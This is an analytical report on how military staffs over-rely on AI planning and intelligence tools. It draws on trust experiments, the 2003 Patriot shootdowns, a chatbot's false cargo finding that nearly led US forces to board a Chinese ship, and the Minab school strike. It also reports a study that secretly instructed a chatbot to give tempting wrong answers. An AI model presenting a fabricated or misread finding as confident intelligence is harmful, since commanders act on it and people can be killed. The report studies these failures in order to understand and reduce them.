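A more ordinary danger is that the staff may have the wrong figure for f. The best DASH-3 tool worked from data that its makers had cleaned beforehand. If a tool has a flaw rate of 3% in such a test and 30% in a field command post, but reviewers still check it as if the test result held, 24% of its plans will be flawed and still pass review, four times the figure for the mediocre tool that nobody trusted.

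### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Real values of c have to come from observing people. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

Respondents did five practice rounds, learning after each whether they had been right, and then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds for each answer. In most test rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, how well tested and trained the adviser was said to be, and whether the recommendation was correct.

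People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, an index combining their knowledge of the technology, familiarity with it and experience using it. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

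The result may be relevant to armed forces that are giving AI to hundreds of thousands of new users, but changing an answer is not the same as overreliance. A respondent who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and then accepts correct advice has used the aid well. The rounds behind the 23% also include some in which the adviser agreed with the respondent, who then had no reason to change anything, so the figure understates how often people changed their answers when the advice contradicted them.

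A figure in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring overreliance by counting only the changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Some knowledge of AI seems to help people judge which advice to take. But there is little evidence about people with the most background in AI. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.3 on an index whose highest score was close to 0.9, so the fall to 16% depends on relatively few people.

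The respondents were also bad at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have given about 50%, so they had good reason to listen to almost any adviser. Respondents with a perfect practice score changed their answers on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

### "Cognitive surrender" at Wharton

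Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested directly whether people accept wrong answers. They distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined task to a tool and keeps reasoning, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which the person adopts the machine's answer without scrutiny. A planner who uses a calculator for the sums in a convoy schedule is offloading, while one who sends the convoy by whatever route a chatbot names would be surrendering.

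Their participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions prompt a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, although ten comes to mind first.

The first experiment was a laboratory study of 359 people. Of these, 121 worked on puzzles alone, while the other 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification each time.

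Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time, so c in the invented example would be about 20%. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

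Shaw and Nave express the gap between those two results as Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. Here it is 2 arcsin √0.710 − 2 arcsin √0.315, or 0.81, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

If the chatbot was right half the time, people who had it still did slightly better overall than people working alone. They solved about 51% of the puzzles, the average of 71.0% and 31.5%, compared with 45.8%. By the same arithmetic, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before it did more harm than good, assuming people kept trusting it as much. The break-even point is so high because people find these puzzles hard, so a staff that usually plans well on its own has much more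 to lose from bad advice.

Motivating people with pay and immediate feedback helped them reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they still accepted more than half. In the third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback.

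The paid group also did much better at solving puzzles unaided. Everyone in this experiment answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64% of people with pay and feedback got it right, compared with 42% of those without. When the chatbot was wrong, the rates were 46% and 31%. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points in the paid group and about 12 in the other. These estimates are rough because each person answered only one unaided puzzle, but they suggest that more capable and motivated people can still be misled, and might even lose more when they defer to a bad answer.

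In the same experiment, people were about equally sure of their answers whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so an executive officer who asks the staff if they are sure may learn little from the reply.

Across all the experiments, which included 1,372 participants and 9,593 puzzle attempts, the gap remained large (h = 0.82). People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test tended to resist, at least in the first experiment. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Dolan (2026) reports that Shaw told the psychology news site PsyPost the work was a clean demonstration of the phenomenon, not a "complete map of AI use in the wild". Shaw added that cognitive surrender can improve both speed and accuracy when the AI is good.

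### People who trusted AI too little

A fact-checking experiment found the opposite fault. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers designed the estimates to be calibrated, so anyone who followed the AI on statements it rated 90% likely to be true would have been right about nine times in ten.

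When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than that. They gave its estimate too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, as theories of overreliance predict, but the resulting loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of the better information.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the contrast. The Wharton chatbot gave definite answers, with reasons, to puzzles that make the wrong answer tempting. The fact-checkers saw only a probability, so they had to decide how far to shift their judgement towards it. A planning tool that explains in confident prose why the boats should cross upstream resembles the chatbot, while one that gives each route a probability of success resembles the fact-checking aid, if such probabilities can be calibrated in war.

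Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model they had used, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best division of labour would still leave some uncertain statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This supports the reasoning behind f(1 − c), because human checks add less as the flaw rate falls. The estimate applies to a task with known answers, where researchers can measure the flaw rate and nobody is trying to deceive the AI.

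### What does not transfer to a trained staff

All three experiments recruited members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to behave differently from anyone else. But in their own results, people who did well when practising the task changed their answers less often, and a trained operator should be much better at it than someone scoring 53%. The 23% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an air-defence crew, and a worse one for officers reviewing a plan.

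The 20% catch rate from Wharton does not transfer to military planning either. Participants worked alone, with little at stake, on puzzles chosen because most people's intuition about them is wrong. Officers know their field, answer to a commander for their mistakes and work beside colleagues who may notice what they miss. In war-gaming, the intelligence officer's job is to defeat the plan. These differences should raise the catch rate, c.

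Other features of a headquarters could lower it. The Wharton participants who did best learned within seconds whether each answer was right, whereas a staff may wait days to find out whether an assumption was wrong and may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked. A plan is also harder to check than a puzzle with one provable answer, because two sound courses of action can look very different. Rank may discourage a captain from challenging an AI-generated plan that the colonel already likes.

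Exercises offer some direct evidence about officers. Section chiefs caught errors at Fort Polk, and players at the Army War College were slow to notice one, but neither exercise shows what share of errors officers catch. Measuring that would require planting a known number of errors in realistic plans and counting how many the staff found. The finding that does carry over from the public experiments is that people can accept a machine's wrong answer, feel more confident because they consulted it, and keep accepting such answers even when money depends on the result.

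### Skill loss as a falling catch rate

The experiments measured c, the share of errors that people catch, over a few minutes, but skill loss would lower it over years. In another invented case, 10% of a tool's plans are flawed and experienced officers catch 80% of those, so 2% of all plans are flawed and get through. Ten years later, the officers who learned to plan by hand have retired, and their successors catch only 40% of the flawed plans. Now 6% get through, although the tool has not changed. To get back to 2%, its developers would have to cut the flaw rate from 10% to about 3.3%.

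A second harm, which f(1 − c) does not include, occurs when the network fails. The staff then has to plan unaided, and the quality of its plans depends entirely on skills it may not have used for months.

Some of the evidence comes from medicine, where AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during an endoscopy, an examination of the inside of the body by camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Shaw and Nave, reported that repeatedly deferring to such recommendations can make doctors worse at diagnosis without AI. Just Security calls the study niche and says only that exposure to AI "might" make endoscopists somewhat less skilled. Even a firm result would show a decline in finding disease unaided, which is related to but different from a decline in catching an AI's mistakes.

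Other research concerns office work and writing. According to Just Security, one group of researchers argues that people who leave their thinking to AI in low-stakes tasks lose practice, and may then have to use their judgement mainly when the stakes are high. A second group found weaker connections between key brain regions when people wrote with AI than when they wrote alone, but that study had not been peer reviewed. Weaker connections during a task also would not show that someone had lost a skill afterwards.

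The Wharton data give a rough indication of what happens when AI help is withdrawn. In the second experiment, everyone had access to the chatbot except on one randomly placed puzzle. Participants with no time limit solved that puzzle 47% of the time, almost the same as the 46% for the group in the first experiment that never had a chatbot. A few minutes of access therefore had no visible effect on how well people solved a puzzle without help. However, the comparison is between different groups of people, and it doesn't measure the effects of years of daily use.

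According to CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by CSET researcher Emelia Probasco examines how the growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. Training matters because that is where the people who will later review AI-generated plans develop their judgement.

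The argument that officers in a headquarters will lose skill rests on the premise that they learn to judge plans by making them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, base this premise on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through practice and is maintained through experience. If software makes the plans, junior officers get less of that practice, and they will later catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes because spotting them takes the same judgement.

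Each step is plausible, but none is certain. How much practice officers lose depends on which work the tool takes over. The brigade at Fort Polk let AI draft its orders but decided for itself where to attack. Checking a plan also does not always require the full skill of planning, since a clerk with a list could check whether every convoy has enough fuel. Any loss of skill would also be slow to appear. The section chiefs at Fort Polk, for instance, had done most of their training before such tools existed.

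### Calculators and navigation aids

The usual reply is that armies have lost skills before and been better off. Few officers miss doing long division by hand, and satellite navigation has replaced much of the daily work of finding a position with map and compass. Kahn notes that early pilots had to work continuously to keep an aircraft stable, while pilots now increasingly supervise systems that do it for them. Even Just Security, which argues for protecting critical thinking, accepts that people can safely hand over some lesser skills and recommends deciding in advance which ones.

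The reply is strong where a tool is reliable and its errors are easy to notice. A working calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and someone who mistypes a number can often tell that the result is far too large. If the calculator breaks, another is easy to find. Much of a convoy schedule is arithmetic, and a staff would lose little by letting good software do it, as long as someone could still tell a two-hour journey from a ten-hour one.

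Relying on satellite navigation is riskier for soldiers than for motorists, because an enemy can jam the signal. A unit that cannot read a map may then get lost at a critical moment, so map reading is worth the training time even if soldiers rarely use it. Relying on AI for planning carries the same risk, and its errors can also be harder to notice. A receiver that has lost its signal usually shows that it has no position, but a planning tool that is wrong about the enemy can still produce a neat map and a confidently worded paragraph. Staff need to be able to plan for themselves to recognize such errors.

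## Overreliance in three military cases

Some military crews and staffs have also acted on wrong information from a machine, although they have more training than the volunteers in the Wharton experiment and far more to lose. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In spring 2026, US forces reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake. On 28 February 2026, American missiles destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, and officials still dispute how much AI contributed. The people involved in these cases were not all trusting the same thing, although all three cases look like overreliance at first.

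### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its computer tracks objects on radar, classifies each one by how it flies and, depending on the setting, either recommends firing or fires by itself. Operating Patriot is very different from planning an attack on a bridge, because the target is already in the air and the crew may have only seconds to act. But official inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns have published their findings, while the American investigations into the two cases from 2026 have not yet done so.

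On 23 March 2003, as a British Tornado was returning from a mission, a Patriot computer labelled it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The Patriot crew's only other source was an electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself as friendly. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment had failed, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

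The academic article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example of the harm the bias can cause. However, the crew that shot down the Tornado checked the label, and the check seemed to confirm it. A neighbouring unit or a higher headquarters might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

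The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not prepared them to spot false alarms. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The crew's trust in the system was therefore one of several causes, and it came from their Army training.

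That training took little account of how rare real targets were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting and only nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognised all nine real missiles, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine true ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would have been false, even though it had labelled 99.99% of the friendly flights correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would have trusted an alarm far too much.

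*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard combat system, which can also track and engage targets automatically. An Aegis captain can choose how much the system may do alone, and the Navy has normally left the decision to fire to a person. CSET, which published the study, concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices of doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. It adds that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, although accidents remain possible.

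In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The data was right and the crew misread it under stress, so keeping the decision with a person does not by itself prevent a wrongful shot. The comparison between the services is also not a controlled one, because a battery defending against ballistic missiles often has less time to respond than a ship, and few ships have operated beneath as many friendly aircraft as there were over Iraq in 2003.

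The time pressure mostly does not carry over to planning, so a staff with a day to plan has a much weaker excuse for accepting a label unread. But an organisation can still teach its planners to trust a tool too much, and experience may not correct this. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make errors of omission. The rarity of real targets matters in planning too. If a planning tool reports something alarming and very unusual, such as a secret weapon on a merchant ship, its good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that it is right this time.

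### The Chinese cargo ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account of the operation relies on four anonymous sources.

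The error began when a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays CNN's account. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

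Commanders treated the report like any other. All four sources said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Officials read the report more closely only shortly before the operation. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

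CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the finding as a hallucination, which would mean that the model made it up. The model might instead have misread an ambiguous item, since some industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who reread the manifest could have spotted an invented item, but it might have taken a specialist in nuclear technology to see that an ambiguous one had been misread.

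The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error, and had the best chance of doing so because they had at least some of the underlying intelligence and knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot. On CNN's account, this was a clear case of overreliance.

The commanders apparently did not know that the finding came from a machine, so the same explanation does not apply to them. They trusted an analyst and a familiar format. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. A commander might have asked where a chatbot's answer on a screen came from, but was less likely to ask once AI had rewritten it as a standard report. General warnings to be sceptical of AI would have been little use to readers who did not know they were reading AI output.

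The same thing could happen at the bridge. If a chatbot guesses that the enemy has wired the bridge with explosives, the staff should list the guess as an assumption and send scouts to confirm it. But if the guess arrives in a formatted report from a higher headquarters, the staff will probably list it as a fact and build all its courses of action around it.

People can make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. But one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." It may have made the 2026 error easier by letting one analyst combine the sources, reach a conclusion and produce a finished report, with fewer colleagues involved who might have raised doubts.

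The evidence for all this is thin, because the many articles about the incident repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not reply to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* also found no official statement from the Pentagon or the Hawaii command.

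Even if every detail is right, the case doesn't show what share of such errors is caught. The public heard about this report because somebody stopped the operation in time. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for verifying AI output, but they didn't say how many errors had been caught or missed.

### The school in Minab

The strike on Minab was part of the opening plan for the war with Iran. On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article carries a Bloomberg investigation whose sources include unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

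Bloomberg puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

Earlier Iranian figures were higher. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) cites state media reports of at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch says its researchers matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. The prosecutor's figure is probably more accurate than the earlier ones because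 it came later and accounts for each group of victims, and because Iran had no obvious reason to lower the toll.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Cohen and colleagues report that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as a single site. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, and in December 2025 dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

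At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years late.

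Centcom then created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database. Others could have caught the mistake at this point. Investigators also looked at the agency that supplies satellite imagery for confirming targets, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it. One former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

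The school was easy to find online. Maps labelled it, and its public website had information about its pupils and teachers, according to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*.

### What is known about AI's part

Staff processed the target list with Maven. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff entered the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the system along with other potential targets, and that it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but much of the work took several minutes with Maven.

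The same officials said some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons that are unclear. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to believe something different from the contract's terms.

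The Wharton participants accepted wrong answers, whereas the Centcom staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the software had checked the data. A driver would make the same mistake by assuming the brakes are good because no warning light is on, in a car that has no brake sensor.

Public accounts leave out several facts needed to determine AI's role. The officials did not say whether the people who expected Maven to flag old data were the ones who handled the school's entry. It is also unclear what the AI contributed to the recommendation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Neither figure shows that a language model proposed the school. Maven might have ranked it, grouped it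 with other naval sites or carried it over from one list to the next.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) says CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, so its account should be read with caution. If it is accurate, some of the failure came from commanders overriding a machine's warning, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. This account and the one of overreliance could still both be true, of different people or systems.

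The Pentagon's report could answer these questions. Investigators began in March, and officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for several months. In October 2026, advisers to the defence secretary were telling colleagues that the department would not release the report before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still going on.

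### AI, the database or speed

Some people who spoke to reporters early on said AI was not to blame. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Human analysts had either missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school or failed to add this information to the database, and software can read far more of this material than people can. According to Reuters, a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

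Later events give Semafor's argument some support. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The staff who expected Maven to do this were therefore not being absurd, but they were relying on a function that, as far as anyone has reported, did not yet exist. Semafor's argument shows only that a different tool might have prevented the strike, not that trust in the existing one made it more likely.

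If the database had recorded the school, the site would not have belonged on a list of naval targets, with or without AI. If Centcom had not had Maven, the entry would still have been wrong, and officers drawing up the list by hand could have copied the error. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Working more slowly might have produced a shorter list or given more people a chance to look at each site.

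More time might also have helped, but less than it seems. The 2019 note had gone unread for more than six years, and several reviews of the building had failed to correct the entry. A few extra days would have saved the school only if somebody had used them to check a recent image or an online map.

Far fewer people were available to check targets because the defence secretary had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking one target against recent images and public maps took fifteen minutes, checking a thousand would take 250 hours. That is 25 hours each for a team of ten, or more than ten days without sleep for one person. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in the planning. Maven had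 shortened the preparation of the target list from hours to minutes, but it had not sped up the checking to a similar degree.

The pool of targeting specialists had also shrunk. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. AI did not cause this loss of skill, but it would lower the catch rate in the same way as a loss that AI did cause. Shanahan also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In September 2026, United Nations investigators similarly found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

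On the public evidence, Minab was mainly a case of overreliance on a database. Planners treated an old entry as current. The demand for a massive first day made it less likely that anyone would question the entry, and Maven helped to meet that demand. If the officials are right that staff expected the software to do a check it did not do, overreliance on AI also contributed, but less.

Distrusting the AI might not have been enough to save the school. An officer who doubted Maven's recommendation and looked the site up in the official database would have found that they agreed, because Maven got its information from that database. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a similar problem when the Tornado's silence seemed to confirm the computer's label. In Minab, the officer would have needed a source that did not depend on the database, such as a satellite image from the previous December.

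## Creativity and predictable plans

Comparing a database entry with a recent satellite image can show that a plan rests on a false fact, but not whether the enemy expects the plan. At the bridge, the brigade could have the correct load rating, speed of the current and number of defenders, and still attack down the one road the defenders have mined. Avoiding that takes creativity, which armies have long treated as part of planning. Hochfellner, for example, describes operational art, the skill of turning strategic aims into coordinated military action, as systematic method combined with experience, creativity and judgement (*Operational Art In The Digital Age*, 2026).

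### Many options, varied options and surprise

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) cites the American Psychological Association's definition of creativity as the ability to produce original work, theories, techniques or thoughts. Creativity in planning means producing options that are both new and workable, because an original plan is useless if nobody can carry it out.

A tool can produce many options that are all similar. The DASH-2 tools produced many options quickly, but ten boat crossings at neighbouring landing sites would amount to one idea. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) divides diversity into how many kinds of option a set contains, how evenly the options are spread across those kinds, and how much the kinds differ. For example, a set of nine boat crossings and one helicopter landing contains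 two kinds, but the split between them is very uneven.

Surprise also differs from originality because it depends on what the enemy expects. A frontal attack is the least original plan available, but it would surprise a defender who had moved his guns upstream to stop the boats. An ingenious crossing would not surprise an enemy who had watched the boats arrive.

The argument that AI makes plans predictable has four premises:

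- Models favour what is typical in the data they learned from.
- Users converge on what the models offer.
- Enemies can anticipate typical plans.
- Surprise matters in war.

If all four hold, staffs that plan with AI will lose battles that more inventive staffs would have won. The research mostly concerns the first two. The third depends on what the enemy knows, and the fourth on how much surprise matters compared with strength.

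### How alike the models' answers are

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, explain why a model might produce typical answers. Because it learns by predicting text, it tends to produce continuations that were common in its training data and to underrepresent rare ones. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the answers more helpful but has also reduced their variety in some studies.

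A model's settings can amplify a mild preference in its data. Suppose 60% of the river crossings in the data are attacks along a road, 30% use boats and 10% use helicopters. A model that copied these shares would suggest helicopters 10% of the time. For a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 squares each share, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and then divides each by their total of 0.46. The model would then suggest the road 78% of the time and helicopters only 2%.

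The journal version of the paper appeared in March 2026 in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, published by Cell Press. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* attributed it to the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the researchers work at the University of Southern California, with funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, according to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. The paper is an opinion piece that reviews other people's experiments, so its claims are only as strong as those experiments.

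The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

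*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a fair comparison. The original paper compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

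The objection matters for anyone who wants to measure the variety of military plans this way. The software will rate two plans as similar if they name the same bridge, battalion and deadline, even if one sends boats and the other helicopters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may be only as conventional as the people they learned from. Testing whether they are more conventional requires a comparison with human answers.

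Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people three standard tests of creativity, including the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a hammer. Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but they resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even when the comparison included only one model from each developer. The study has since appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

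Other studies also find that AI answers vary less than human ones. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 23 models in 13 languages. In every language, a model's repeated answers were more similar than answers from different people, and the gap was statistically significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language. This comparison is uneven because a person can't answer the same question afresh fifty times, but answers from different models were also more similar than answers from different people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that the AI sets were less diverse than the human ones in all 32 comparisons. In the studies it pooled, which used the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4, the gap ranged from 0.38 to more than 5 standard deviations.

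Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance (1 minus similarity) between answers from different developers' models. The distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest on the Alternative Uses Test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on ordinary open-ended requests. They call the analysis preliminary, and they collected one answer per model to each prompt. They also scored each list of uses as a single text, so part of the decline could come from models adopting a similar format.

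These studies give fairly good support to the premise that models favour typical answers when asked for metaphors, product names or uses for a hammer, but none of them tested models on military planning. The closest evidence points the other way. Shrivastava and colleagues found that five models gave widely varying advice when asked repeatedly about the same crisis over Taiwan. A model that produces conventional metaphors can therefore still give erratic advice about war, but this variety is of little help to a planner unless the unusual answers are also workable.

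### Staffs that share a model

The similarity of AI answers appears to carry over into the work of people who use them. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people's ideas became less diverse when they worked with AI. The average drop was large, at 0.86 standard deviations, but only some of the studies measured diversity, and it is unclear whether the result holds beyond GPT-4 and written tasks. In one experiment that Wenger and Kenett describe, writers who used GPT-4 produced stories that were individually more creative than those of writers working alone, but more similar to one another. Each writer had reason to be pleased with the tool, because the loss of diversity was visible only to someone who compared the stories.

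Sourati and colleagues cite research in which users tended to pick a suggested continuation that was good enough instead of writing detailed instructions. A tired planning staff has good reason to do the same. Dehghani also told Defense One that models' step-by-step reasoning can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions. His claim is a plausible extension of the research to intelligence work, but he offered no experiment on analysts to support it.

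The effect could be larger across an army than within one headquarters. Many headquarters use Maven, and if they all plan with the same model, an enemy who studies a few of their attacks learns something about how all of them plan. Using the same model also gives them a common security weakness.

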